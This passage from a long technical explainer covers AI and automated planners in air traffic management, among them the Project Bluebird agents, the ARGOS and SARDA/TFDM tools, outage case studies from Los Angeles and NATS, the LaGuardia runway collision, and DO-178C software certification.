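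Local managers can refuse a recommendation, but they may find it hard to judge because they know the weather and staffing nearby, while the reason for a reroute may lie several hundred miles away. Refusals can also cause problems elsewhere. In the example of 15 aircraft, if the manager of the neighboring sector refuses flight B, the flight will take its usual route and the first sector will get 13 aircraft, unless someone makes a new plan before B takes off.

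People short of time may accept recommendations without checking them. The lawmakers cited this tendency, known as automation bias, in October. A good record can make it worse, because a tired manager has little reason to examine a recommendation after 99 in a row have turned out well. Regularly showing managers how far off recent forecasts were could help them decide when to doubt a recommendation.

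Dependence on SMART grows more slowly. The FAA expects the tool to increase airspace capacity, and airlines would probably use that capacity for more flights. If SMART then fails on a busy day, managers have to handle more traffic than they ever did with their older methods, which they have practiced less recently. The safe response is to cut traffic sharply, which causes long delays but keeps controllers' workload manageable.

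### Los Angeles, 2014

Two earlier outages, neither involving AI, show how a single flight plan can force such a cut. Both began in software that processes flight plans and passes the results to controllers.

On April 30, 2014, the en route center for the Los Angeles area received a flight plan for a U-2, a spy plane that flies at around 60,000 feet. According to the FAA's explanation at the time, the plane was flying under visual flight rules, which pilots normally use at low altitude, so the computer began processing a route below 10,000 feet. The many calculations needed to keep that route clear of other low-altitude flights used up much of the computer's memory and interrupted its other work.

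The FAA held flights on the ground and fixed the problem within about an hour. It then added memory and changed the system to require a specific altitude for each flight plan. The altitude requirement removed this trigger, but the extra memory only raises the limit, so another unusual plan could still reach it. A stronger safeguard is to cap the time and memory that any one flight plan can use, and pass plans that reach the cap to a person.

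### The United Kingdom, 2023

On August 28, 2023, a flight plan for a trip from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the main flight-plan computer of NATS, the UK's air traffic service, and then its backup. The plan was valid, but its route contained two points with the same code, DVL. One was Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other was Deauville in France. NATS's own investigation and an independent review for the UK Civil Aviation Authority explain what happened:

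1. The software had two versions of the route, the airline's filed version and a longer list of points from the European flight-planning system. It had to extract the part that crossed the UK.
2. It found the points where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace in the longer list.
3. The exit point did not appear in the filed version, so the software looked for the next point after it that did. That was DVL, meaning Deauville.
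4. It searched the filed version for DVL and found Devils Lake first. The flight now seemed to leave the UK before entering it.
5. The software could not resolve the contradiction and shut down, so that it would not send controllers false data.
6. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and shut down too.

All this took less than 20 seconds. Controllers could still see and talk to aircraft, and the system had about four hours of flight data stored. But staff had to enter new plans by hand, so NATS restricted traffic. Nobody could do the restart remotely, and an engineer needed about 90 minutes to reach the site. Repairs took about six hours in total. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

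Shutting down was a reasonable response to corrupt data, but one unreadable plan did not justify stopping all the others. The software could have set that plan aside for a person to check and continued with the rest.

### Rare inputs and identical backups

NATS reported that the software had processed more than 15 million flight plans before this one. Even if none of them had caused a failure, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 5 million plans causes one. At 3 million plans a year, there could still be a failure about every 20 months. They therefore have to construct unusual but valid inputs, such as duplicate names, missing altitudes and routes that enter the same airspace twice.

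A second computer protects against broken hardware, because two machines rarely break at the same moment. It does not protect against an input that stops both. If *p* is the chance that a hardware fault stops one machine on a given day, and *q* is the chance that a plan arrives that their shared code can't handle, then

$$P(\text{both stop})\approx p^2+q$$

With *p* = 1 in 1,000, hardware faults alone would stop both machines about once in a million days. If *q* is 1 in 10,000, both stop about once in 10,000 days, a hundred times as often. A third identical machine would barely change that rate.

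A backup with different code can keep running on an input that stops the main system, although two teams working from the same specification may make the same mistake. For flow management, the simplest alternative is trained people using older tools under a lower traffic limit. This could work well if SMART fails, provided that managers practice working without it and the FAA knows how much traffic they can then handle.

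## Advising controllers on individual aircraft

Flow managers limit how many aircraft enter a sector, but the sector's controllers must keep those aircraft apart. The usual minimum separation in the airspace between airports is 5 nautical miles (NM) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if they are on course to break both limits at once. Controllers try to resolve conflicts several minutes ahead, long before collision avoidance equipment in the cockpit would react.

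### One conflict, several solutions

Software can help with three steps:

1. Predict each aircraft's path from its position, speed, route and latest instructions.
2. Check every pair of aircraft for a conflict. With 20 aircraft, there are 190 pairs.
3. Search for a change of heading, level or speed that removes the conflict without causing another.

For the second step, let **r** be one aircraft's position relative to the other, and **w** its relative velocity. If both fly straight, the time *t*\* until they are closest and their distance *d* at that moment are

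$$t^*=-\frac{\mathbf r\cdot\mathbf w}{|\mathbf w|^2},\qquad d=|\mathbf r+\mathbf w\,t^*|$$

Suppose aircraft A flies east and aircraft B flies north, both at 35,000 feet and 450 knots (7.5 NM per minute). Their tracks cross 60 NM ahead of A and 63 NM ahead of B. Then **r** = (60, −63) and **w** = (−7.5, 7.5), so they will be closest in 8.2 minutes, when they will be only 2.1 NM apart. The table shows what the controller could tell B to do now, assuming that after a turn B rejoins its route 60 NM beyond the crossing.

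| Instruction to B | Closest horizontal distance (NM) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | Loss of separation |
| Slow down by 30 knots | 5.1 | 36 seconds by the time B reaches the crossing |
| Turn 5 degrees left | 5.9 | 4 seconds |
| Turn 10 degrees left | 9.7 | 16 seconds |
| Descend 1,000 feet | 2.1, but at different levels | Extra fuel |

All four instructions meet the minimum, and a planner that minimizes delay and fuel would probably pick the 5-degree turn. Many controllers would dislike that choice because the distance shrinks to 4.9 NM if B flies 12 knots faster than predicted, so someone has to watch the pair for eight minutes. Once B has descended, the two aircraft stay separated whatever their speeds, even if B's radio fails. Other controllers may dislike the descent because it burns fuel, may need the agreement of the controller below, and leaves B waiting for a climb later.

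The UK's NATS teaches trainees to "ensure" separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this is a stricter standard than a predicted distance above the minimum. The descent meets it, but the 5-degree turn does not.

### Tools already in service

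Controllers at the NATS center in Swanwick have used a tool called iFACTS since 2011. It predicts flight paths up to 18 minutes ahead and marks pairs of aircraft that may come too close. Controllers can also enter a possible instruction to check whether it would cause a conflict before they give it, but they have to come up with the instruction themselves. Carvell and colleagues write that no system in operation automates the decision about which instruction to give.

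For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed two UK operations rooms and interviewed controllers. The conflict detection tools rely on the instructions controllers enter, so if a controller gives a pilot one flight level and enters another, the prediction will be wrong. Controllers learn from experience and from colleagues which situations a tool handles badly, and they check it against other tools when in doubt. They are trained never to rely on tools alone.

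Arrival-sequencing aids work out the order in which aircraft should land and a landing time for each. If two aircraft would reach the runway together, the software might schedule one 90 seconds later, and the controller decides whether to slow that aircraft down or send it on a longer path. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes an early American system of this kind, CTAS, and cites estimated fuel savings of 45 to 135 kg per landing.

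### Automating the easy flights at Maastricht

EUROCONTROL's center in Maastricht, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over the Benelux countries and part of Germany, wants to automate more of the controller's work. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, its ARGOS project would display the conflict-free solutions, propose the best one and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, carry it out on its own.

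In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Hendrickx describes two routes to that goal. The first gradually gives the computer more work on every flight, until controllers mainly monitor its decisions. The second automates simple situations completely and then widens the definition of "simple". Maastricht chose the second because it avoids the monitoring stage. In complex situations, the controller would decide with support from the computer.

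ARGOS requires more separation between aircraft the further ahead it predicts, from 5 NM now to 6 NM one minute ahead and 8 NM eight minutes ahead. By that rule, the 5-degree turn above would fail and the 10-degree turn would pass. To check execution, after sending a climb instruction by data link, the system compares it with the crew's selected altitude, which the aircraft reports.

The hard part is deciding which flights are simple and noticing when one no longer is. A thunderstorm can make several routine flights complex within minutes, and the controller would then take over aircraft that nobody had been following closely.

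ARGOS was still a prototype when Hendrickx described it. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that it was not yet in operation, and there seems to be no later public report of it in service.

### Project Bluebird

NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter are studying how much of a controller's job software could do. Their Project Bluebird has built a digital twin of the airspace over England and Wales, a simulation that reproduces real sectors, routes, procedures and traffic. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a store of more than 20 million recorded flights and a live data feed. Users can give an AI agent control of one or more sectors while the surrounding traffic follows its recorded path.

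The twin varies each aircraft's speed and rate of climb or descent, because controllers never know these exactly. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error in the predicted descent rate was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for a standard industry model. An error of that size lasting two minutes would still add up to more than the minimum vertical separation, so an agent that planned for a single predicted path would be unsafe.

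By January 2026, the project had developed five mature agents. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with controllers. Falcon represents each flight as a series of points and levels, then uses an optimization program to adjust them all.

Another agent, Mallard, searches for a plan, as Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*:

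1. Simulate the sector up to an hour ahead and find the earliest conflict.
2. Try the first strategy on a ranked list, which includes moving aircraft to parallel lanes, a descent, a climb and matching speeds.
3. Simulate everything again with different winds and pilot delays, and with 15 minutes of lost radio contact.
4. If another conflict appears, treat it the same way, up to three changes deep. If that fails, go back and try the next strategy.
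5. Accept the first plan that keeps all aircraft apart.

Mallard has six strategies for each conflict and searches up to three levels deep, so it tries at most 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 combinations. The search is this small because Mallard assumes future airspace with fixed lanes and doesn't have to search dozens of headings for each aircraft. It also saves time by accepting the first safe plan it finds, though a better one may exist. So far, Mallard has resolved conflicts in a small set of simplified exercises.

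### Grading software like a trainee

Bluebird's researchers test agents on exercises from the five-month basic course that every new NATS trainee takes. Each agent controls a fictional sector in three 30-minute runs. An instructor watches and grades each run, and a certified assessor then reviews the reports. The agents send instructions through a software interface, so the test doesn't cover radio communication or human factors such as resilience after a mistake.

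| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Both agents failed, because a trainee has to be satisfactory in every competency and neither was satisfactory on safety. Neither let two aircraft lose separation, but they did not always ensure it. The comments on Hawk list six such cases and one unsafe instruction. A score that counted only losses of separation would have been perfect, but it would have been weak evidence of safety, since zero losses in an hour and a half is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to two an hour.

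Between the rounds, the developers changed Hawk's rules to correct faults the assessors had described. Both rounds seem to have used the same three exercises, so the better grades may overstate how well Hawk would handle unfamiliar traffic.

The grades are reasonably consistent. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some performed by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between instructors' scores was a moderate 0.59, and the instructors disagreed no more about the agents than about the trainees.

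No Bluebird agent has controlled real aircraft. Karp and Iannotta describe an early trial in which an agent handled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the recorded traffic above. The project planned a "shadow" trial for 2026, in which an agent would receive live data but send instructions only to simulated copies of the aircraft. Data can leave the operations room but not return. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) still listed this trial as an aim in January. NATS (2026) showed Bluebird to European colleagues at its research laboratory, but no results from a live shadow trial or grades for new agents seem to have been published by early December.

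Even in a successful shadow trial, once an agent's instruction differs from the real controller's, the simulated aircraft leaves the real one's path, and the trial can no longer show how the actual pilot would have responded.

The twin's first operational use was in recruitment. NATS used a version of it to assess applicants for controller training in autumn 2025.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

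The European research project MUFASA tested whether controllers would accept advice that matched their own way of working. In the largest trial, described in Leonardo Times, 16 Irish controllers first resolved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. In a later session, a decision aid suggested a solution to each conflict, which they could accept or reject. Half the suggestions repeated the controller's own earlier solution, presented as the software's advice. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently.

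Controllers accepted advice in their own style more often and responded to it faster. But they still rejected 61 of the 256 replays (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*. If the cases were independent, the true rate would probably be between 19% and 29%, but they came from only 16 controllers, so the uncertainty is greater than that range suggests.

TU Delft suggests two explanations. Controllers may solve the same conflict differently on different days, or they may dislike advice from any source, even a colleague. No planner can match a preference that changes from day to day, and better matching would not help controllers who object to any advice. A follow-up project in 2014 and 2015 investigated the causes.

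The experiment also gives a baseline for judging other tools. If controllers reject a quarter of their own solutions, 75% may be the highest acceptance rate developers can expect for a tool, and a rejection is weak evidence that the advice was dangerous. For example, if one advisory in 1,000 were unsafe, and controllers rejected 95% of the unsafe ones and 24% of the rest, only about one rejection in 250 would involve unsafe advice.

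### When a person can override

Procter and Rouncefield distinguish an agent that only advises from one that controls the sector under a person's supervision. An unsafe recommendation has no effect unless somebody accepts it, whereas the supervisor of a controlling agent has to stop an unsafe instruction before it takes effect.

Suppose an agent wrongly tells an aircraft to climb at 2,000 feet per minute toward another 3,000 feet directly above it. They lose separation after one minute. If giving a new instruction and waiting for the crew to respond takes 25 seconds, the supervisor has 35 seconds to notice the error and choose a remedy. Mallard's design makes this harder in one respect, because it alerts the controller when its search fails and so passes on the most difficult conflicts. When it does so, it also sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels, which may give the controller more time.

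Supervisors also lose practice. UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their qualification for a sector. If an agent made most of the decisions, a controller could meet that requirement and still get little practice. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating people between roles and having them still control some traffic themselves.

Automation bias and false alarms can also weaken supervision. Suppose one pair of aircraft in 1,000 is in conflict, and the software detects 99% of conflicts but also flags 1% of harmless pairs. Out of 100,000 pairs, it would flag 99 real conflicts and 999 false ones. About ten of every eleven alerts would be false, and controllers may learn to dismiss alerts. Larger margins, such as the 8 NM in ARGOS, catch more real conflicts but also flag more harmless pairs.

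Override is therefore a weak safeguard for an agent that acts alone, which would also need automatic checks like those beneath Earth Observing-1's planner.

### Asking the planner "why not?"

A controller can judge advice better if the reasons are available. Maria Fox, Derek Long and Daniele Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, proposed answering questions such as "Why didn't you do something else?" by planning again with the questioner's choice forced in. Suppose the planner advises turning B by 10 degrees, and the controller asks why B should not descend:

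1. The software adds a new fact to the domain model, "B has descended as requested", which only that descent can make true.
2. It adds this fact to the goal, so every valid plan must now include the descent.
3. It runs the planner again.
4. It shows the differences between the two plans.

The new plan might also have to turn a third aircraft, C, which is flying at 34,000 feet. The answer is then that descending B would take two instructions instead of one. The controller may know that C is about to leave that level. If so, the controller has discovered by asking the question that the planner lacked this information, and descending B may be better after all.

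Sometimes the forced plan is better than the original, because many planners stop before finding the best plan. If the planner finds no plan, the descent may be impossible or the search may have run out of time, and the software has to show which.

The comparison relies on the planner's own model, as a plan validator does, so an explanation based on a wrong wind forecast will still look convincing. Each question also takes time, so the method suits training and reviews better than a conflict one minute away. Mallard's designers likewise propose a simple display for live work and a detailed record of Mallard's choices for later study.

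Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, found that when people question a plan, they usually ask why it contains one thing rather than another. In a second study, users benefited from exploring plans through such questions. Controllers who reviewed Mallard's reasoning found it broadly familiar, but the Mallard team has not yet measured whether Mallard's displays help controllers. No published study seems to have tested replanning on request with controllers handling traffic.

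Such a test would have to include bad advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people explanations of an AI system's answers to reading and reasoning tasks. The explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. If the same happened in air traffic control, controllers given explanations could accept more of a planner's advice and find its errors harder to catch.

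## Scheduling and routing aircraft on the ground

Planning taxi movements means deciding when each aircraft should leave its gate and which taxiways it should use to avoid meeting another aircraft head-on. Airports already use software that recommends when individual flights should move on the ground, and the systems in use at US airports deal mainly with timing.

### When to leave the gate

Suppose ten aircraft push back from their gates together and reach the runway at the same time, and the runway can take one departure every 90 seconds. The first takes off at once, and the last waits 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 minutes with its engines running. Their waits total 67.5 minutes. At about 3 gallons a minute, the rate implied by NASA's totals from a trial at Charlotte, North Carolina, they burn about 200 gallons in the queue.

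A planner can instead assign each aircraft a takeoff slot and work backward:

$$\text{pushback time}=\text{takeoff slot}-\text{expected taxi time}-\text{buffer}$$

With a three-minute buffer, the last aircraft waits 13.5 minutes, 10.5 of them at the gate with its engines off. This saves fuel, but the aircraft takes off no earlier than before.

The buffer covers errors in the expected taxi time. An aircraft that loses more than three minutes misses its slot, which is wasted unless the next aircraft is ready to use it. A delay that affects every aircraft is a greater danger. The last column below shows the results if something blocks the only taxiway to the runway for six minutes partway through the sequence.

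| Buffer | Total wait with engines on (min) | Fuel burned waiting (gallons) | Departures lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No holding at the gate | 67.5 | 200 | 0 |
| 6 minutes | 45 | 135 | 0 |
| 3 minutes | 25.5 | 75 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A queue at the runway is useful up to a point. Holding an aircraft at its gate keeps the gate occupied, and an arriving aircraft may need it.

### SARDA in simulation

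NASA developed the Spot and Runway Departure Advisor (SARDA) to calculate such times. A "spot" is the point where an aircraft passes from the ramp, the area around the gates, to the taxiways that the FAA's tower controls. At large US airports, ramp controllers who work for an airline, the airport or a contractor decide when aircraft push back. Hayashi, Hoang and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Pushback Decision-Support Tool Concept for Charlotte Douglas International Airport*, describe how a version for these ramp controllers works:

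1. Every 10 seconds, the scheduler takes in the positions of aircraft and the arrivals and departures due in the next 15 minutes.
2. It estimates when each aircraft could reach the runway if nothing got in its way.
3. It works out the gap required between each pair of takeoffs, for example to let the turbulence behind a large aircraft fade.
4. An optimization program finds the runway sequence with the lowest total delay.
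5. The scheduler works backward from each takeoff to a pushback time, and gives priority to departures whose gates an arrival needs.

The ramp controller sees a figure such as "7 min" next to a flight, which means the flight should wait seven minutes if its pilot asks to push back now.

In a 2012 simulation of Dallas/Fort Worth airport, an earlier version cut taxi delay by 60% and fuel use by 33% in heavy traffic. But aircraft in that simulation pushed back at the ideal moment and could pass through one another on the ramp. NASA built a more realistic simulator for Charlotte. Six of the airport's ramp controllers worked in it in pairs for a total of 48 one-hour runs, half of them with advice.

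| Average per departure | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi delay (seconds) | 403 | 347 |
| Total delay, including time at the gate (seconds) | 500 | 529 |

Fuel use fell by 10–12%, and the runway handled as many takeoffs as before. Total delay was longer mostly because American, the airport's main airline, let other airlines' flights push back on request, and some of these took slots on a departure route that required 15 miles between aircraft. Without the flights on that route, total delays were 441 and 447 seconds. Exempting some flights from a planner can remove much of its benefit.

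### From the Charlotte trial to the FAA

NASA then tested a broader set of tools at Charlotte in Airspace Technology Demonstration 2 (ATD-2), which linked the schedules of the ramp, the runway and the airspace above. *Alternatives for Scheduling Departures for Efficient Surface Metering in ATD-2* describes one of the project's simulations, in which more aircraft reached the taxiways on time when ramp controllers first followed the advised times at the gate.

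The field trial began in September 2017. NASA credits it with saving 1,015,735 gallons of fuel, 5,507 hours of engine time and 837.6 hours of delay by the time fuel savings passed a million gallons. The fuel figure is an estimate based on time held at the gate and the earlier takeoff times some flights obtained. It counts each minute held at the gate as a minute less in the queue, but in the SARDA simulation an extra 90 seconds at the gate cut taxi delay by only 56 seconds. The delay savings probably came from the earlier takeoff times, because holding a flight at the gate does not make it leave sooner.

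NASA handed the technology to the FAA in September 2021, and the FAA planned to install it at 27 airports starting in 2022, according to AIN's *NASA Transfers Revolutionary ATM Tech to FAA* (2021). It became part of the Terminal Flight Data Manager (TFDM), which also replaces the paper strips that tower controllers use to track flights.

TFDM began operating at Charlotte in May 2024 and first held flights there operationally on December 11, 2024. Rogers and Amen (2025), in *Surface Collaboration Team (SCT)*, give the results for the two runways:

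| Measure | Runway 18L | Runway 18C |
|---|---|---|
| Flights in the program when it was approved | 24 | 23 |
| Flights that staff could hold | 8 | 11 |
| Total time held (minutes) | 19 | 12 |
| Left the gate within 5 minutes of the target | 75% | 91% |
| Reached the taxiways within 5 minutes of the target | 63% | 64% |

The 31 minutes of holding would have saved roughly 95 gallons. The compliance figures are weak evidence because the window was so wide. On runway 18C, the average assigned hold was 2 minutes, so a flight that ignored its hold could still count as compliant. The team had deliberately kept the test small, and no hold caused a gate conflict. Airlines were still concerned about holding flights past their planned departure times.

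In 2024, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's Terminal Flight Data Manager (TFDM) program was nearly three years late. Costs had risen by almost 20% since 2016, and the FAA had cut the number of sites from 89 to 49. The inspector general also told the FAA to fix problems with how TFDM presents critical flight information to controllers.

The FAA's *TFDM Implementation Map and Timeline*, last updated in September 2025, lists 27 large airports that get the full system and 22 that get mainly the electronic strips. Leidos, which makes the system, says installation at Reagan National in Washington began in June 2025 and took 45% less time than the usual 18 months (Passenger Terminal Today). ACI-NA (2026), an airport association, reported that as of April 2026 the US modernization plan still included expanding TFDM and deploying it faster.

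### Routes that do not meet head-on

Choosing taxiways is a case of path planning for many vehicles. The planner divides the taxiways into segments and gives each aircraft a segment for every time step. If *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the segment of aircraft *i* at time *t*, then for every pair of aircraft *i* and *j*

$$x_i(t)\ne x_j(t),\qquad \bigl(x_i(t),\,x_i(t+1)\bigr)\ne\bigl(x_j(t+1),\,x_j(t)\bigr)$$

The first condition keeps two aircraft out of the same segment, and the second stops them from swapping places, which would make them collide head-on.

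Suppose a single taxiway has four segments in a row. A departure enters from the left and an arrival from the right, and each moves forward whenever the next segment is free.

| Step | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Departure → | | | ← Arrival |
| 2 | | Departure → | ← Arrival | |
| 3 | | Departure, stuck | Arrival, stuck | |

Neither aircraft broke the rule, but each now needs the segment the other occupies. This is a deadlock, like the one between the Remote Agent's two threads. Airliners normally can't reverse without a tug, so clearing the deadlock could take many minutes.

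A planner avoids it by reserving the whole corridor for one direction at a time. If the corridor takes 2 minutes to cross and the arrival gets there 30 seconds after the departure, there are three options:

| Option | Departure's delay (min) | Arrival's delay (min) | Total (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure first | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Arrival first | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Arrival takes a detour that adds 1 minute | 0 | 1 | 1 |

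Charlotte has a corridor like this on its ramp, and SARDA suggested which arrivals should bypass it. The bypass used taxiways that belonged to the FAA's tower, so a ramp manager had to ask for permission. The display did not distinguish the software's suggestions from the ramp controllers' own requests, so the manager had to check with the ramp controller each time. Hayashi and colleagues think this extra work canceled out the benefit of the pushback advice in that part of the ramp.

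With more aircraft, there are too many combinations of routes and starting times to try them all. One shortcut is to plan routes one aircraft at a time, with each avoiding the segments already reserved. This is fast, but an early choice can leave a later aircraft without a route. Another method, conflict-based search, plans every route separately and looks for the first conflict, where two aircraft would use the same segment at the same time. It then tries two versions of the plan, each banning a different one of the two aircraft from that segment at that time, and repeats until no conflicts remain.

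Real aircraft rarely keep to a timetable measured in seconds. If one is slow, a plan that fixes only the times may fail, but a plan that fixes the order at each junction still works. Such a plan might have an arriving aircraft enter a corridor only after a departing one has left it.

### Route lights, tugs and automatic taxiing

Pilots usually receive a route by radio as a list of taxiway letters, which they have to remember and find on a map, often in the dark. At some airports, including London Heathrow and Seoul Incheon, green lights along the taxiway centerline switch on ahead of each aircraft to show the way. This makes a wrong turn less likely and lets the route change without a long radio message. But if the routing system makes an error, the lights can lead a crew to the wrong place.

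Engine-off taxiing saves fuel in a different way from gate holding. TaxiBot, a tug that the pilot steers from the cockpit, has towed airliners with passengers on board at Frankfurt and Delhi. When a tug is used, the planner must also allow time to detach it and warm up the engines before takeoff, and find a route back for the tug.

Automatic taxiing is less advanced. In a research project that ended in 2020, Airbus used cameras and image recognition to make an A350-1000 taxi, take off and land automatically. Such tests show that an airliner can follow a taxiway by itself, but not that it could share a busy airport with fire trucks and other aircraft.

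### Seven vehicles, two radar targets

A planner can only keep aircraft away from traffic that appears in its data. TFDM gets positions from ASDE-X, a system that combines radar with signals from transponders, according to the FAA's *TFDM Surface Metering*. ASDE-X also warns controllers of likely runway collisions, but it gave no warning before an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck while landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport on March 22, 2026. Both pilots died. No AI planner was involved, but the accident shows that the data can miss a vehicle on a runway.

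The truck was leading a group of seven vehicles to an emergency, and none of them had a transponder. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) explains that the vehicles stood so close together that their radar echoes kept merging and separating. ASDE-X showed two targets instead of seven and could not establish a reliable track for any vehicle, so it could not predict a conflict with the jet.

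| Seconds before the collision (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 33 | Red lights at the runway entrance switch on; the truck is standing 460 feet from the runway |
| 20 | The controller clears the group to cross; the jet is 4,400 feet from the crossing |
| 17 | The truck starts to move |
| 12 | The controller tells the truck to stop, but it speeds up |
| 7 | The jet touches down; the truck has passed the line where vehicles must wait |
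| 4 | The controller again tells the truck to stop |
| 3 | The red lights switch off |

Transponders would have given ASDE-X better tracks, but it is less clear that an alert would have prevented the collision. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said this question needed more work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the alert depended on the truck moving toward the runway, it could have come at most about five seconds before the controller's first "stop". A firefighter in the truck heard that call but did not know whom it was for. A warning inside the truck might have been more useful. The truck's tablet showed nearby aircraft but could not predict collisions.

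In another case the NTSB investigated, ASDE-X sounded an alarm about a takeoff and a landing on different runways. The controller canceled the takeoff four seconds later, and both aircraft left their runways safely.

In May 2025, the FAA had urged airports with such systems to put transponders on their vehicles. LaGuardia added them to its emergency vehicles after the accident. ASDE-X is installed at 35 airports, according to Fortune (2026). Many others are getting a simpler display under the FAA's Surface Awareness Initiative, which had reached 100 of a planned 220 airports by September 2026 (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Deploys 100th Surface Surveillance System in ATC Modernization Push*). This display relies on positions broadcast by the aircraft and vehicles themselves, so a vehicle without a transmitter would not appear on it.

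### Wrong turns and changing plans

A correct route helps only if the crew follows it. In January 2023, an airliner at New York's JFK airport crossed a runway without permission while another airliner was taking off. The NTSB recommended that crews say each runway's number aloud before crossing it, and that the FAA review the rules for when its runway lights turn red.

Software that knows the assigned route can compare it with the aircraft's position and raise an alarm, but there may be little time to respond. At 17 knots, the taxi speed that Hayashi and colleagues used, an aircraft covers 300 feet in about 10 seconds. If the software needs 3 seconds to confirm a wrong turn and the controller needs 4 seconds to respond, the crew has 3 seconds left to hear the instruction and stop. Sending the alert straight to the cockpit saves some of that time. Honeywell's SURF-A system gives pilots such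 alerts when they are on a collision course, and three Phoenix airports plan to test it for ground vehicles (Daleo, 2026, *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles*).

Frequent changes to a plan can also cause errors. SARDA recalculated its schedule every 10 seconds, which could have raised a flight's remaining wait from one minute to four. NASA therefore added a freeze that let a flight's hold get shorter but not longer once it had two minutes or less to wait. As a result, the planner can't delay that flight further if the taxiways suddenly fill up.

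Routes need an even longer freeze, because each change takes a radio call and a reply. If 20 taxiing aircraft each got a new route every 10 minutes, and each exchange took 10 seconds, the changes alone would take up a third of the time on the frequency. At LaGuardia, the first call from the emergency vehicles went unheard because someone else was transmitting.

### A route is not permission to cross

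The shortest route to a gate often crosses a runway, and a planner that minimizes taxi time will choose it. The route assumes that the runway will be clear when the aircraft arrives, but only a controller can confirm that it is clear at that moment and allow the aircraft to cross. Treating the route as a clearance is dangerous because the route may be several minutes old, and whether a runway is safe to cross can change within seconds. At LaGuardia, a controller cleared a truck and the six vehicles behind it to cross when a jet was 20 seconds from the crossing, and the truck took 15 seconds just to reach the runway.

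Green route lights should therefore end at a row of red lights before each runway, which the controller switches off for one crossing at a time. The entrance lights at LaGuardia add an independent check, because they turn red automatically when an aircraft is about to land or take off. They worked that night even though the collision alert did not, because they depend only on the position of the aircraft using the runway, not the truck's.

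The truck drove past the lights anyway. US procedures tell drivers and pilots to stop at these lights even after a controller has cleared them to cross, so the safeguard depends on people trusting a light over a controller's direct instruction. The lights also switch off 2 to 3 seconds before the aircraft reaches the crossing, to avoid delaying traffic needlessly. That is safe for a vehicle waiting at the line, but one moving at 30 mph covers about 90 to 130 feet in that time.

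## What regulators ask before a planner may operate

A regulator must approve ACAS X equipment before an airliner can carry it, whereas NASA's own managers decided whether the Remote Agent could fly. The strictest rules apply to software on board aircraft. Engineers wrote them for programs in which somebody has specified every response in advance, and that isn't true of planners.

### How aviation approves software

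Aviation regulators accept a standard called DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Developers who follow it take four steps:

1. They work out what would happen if the software failed. The worst outcome sets its level, from A to E.
2. They write down what the software must do, first in general terms and then in enough detail to program from.
3. They link every requirement to the code that fulfills it, and all code back to a requirement. This traceability exposes missing functions and code that nobody asked for.
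4. They test every requirement and measure how much of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, they have to explain it, test it or remove it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to change a decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
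| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | Requirements only |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program advises a climb if another aircraft is both close and below. Level C requires only one test, with an aircraft that is close and below. Level B also requires a test in which the program does not advise a climb. Level A requires three tests: one with an aircraft that is both close and below, one with an aircraft that is close but not below, and one with an aircraft that is below but not close.

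### Where a planner does not fit

A planner has too many possible outputs to list in advance. A drone with ten deliveries, for example, can make them in 3,628,800 different orders. Developers can instead require every route to have a certain property, such as staying out of closed airspace, but they can test only a tiny fraction of the possible routes.

The second is that a planner's behavior depends on its domain model, which is data. In the satellite example at the start, a planner without the condition "camera is off" produces a plan that fails in orbit. The search program reads conditions from the table in a loop, and the same loop runs whether or not that condition is there, so tests could cover all of the code and still miss the error. DO-178C requires developers to verify every element in data files that change how software behaves, but this doesn't reveal a missing element. Checking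 each element could also miss bugs like some of the Remote Agent's, which appeared only with particular combinations of values.

Third, developers have to analyze the longest time their code can take. A table lookup takes about the same time each time, but a search can take a thousand times longer on one problem than on a similar one. Developers usually stop the search at a deadline and use a fallback, such as the previous plan. They then have to show that the fallback is safe whenever the search might fail.

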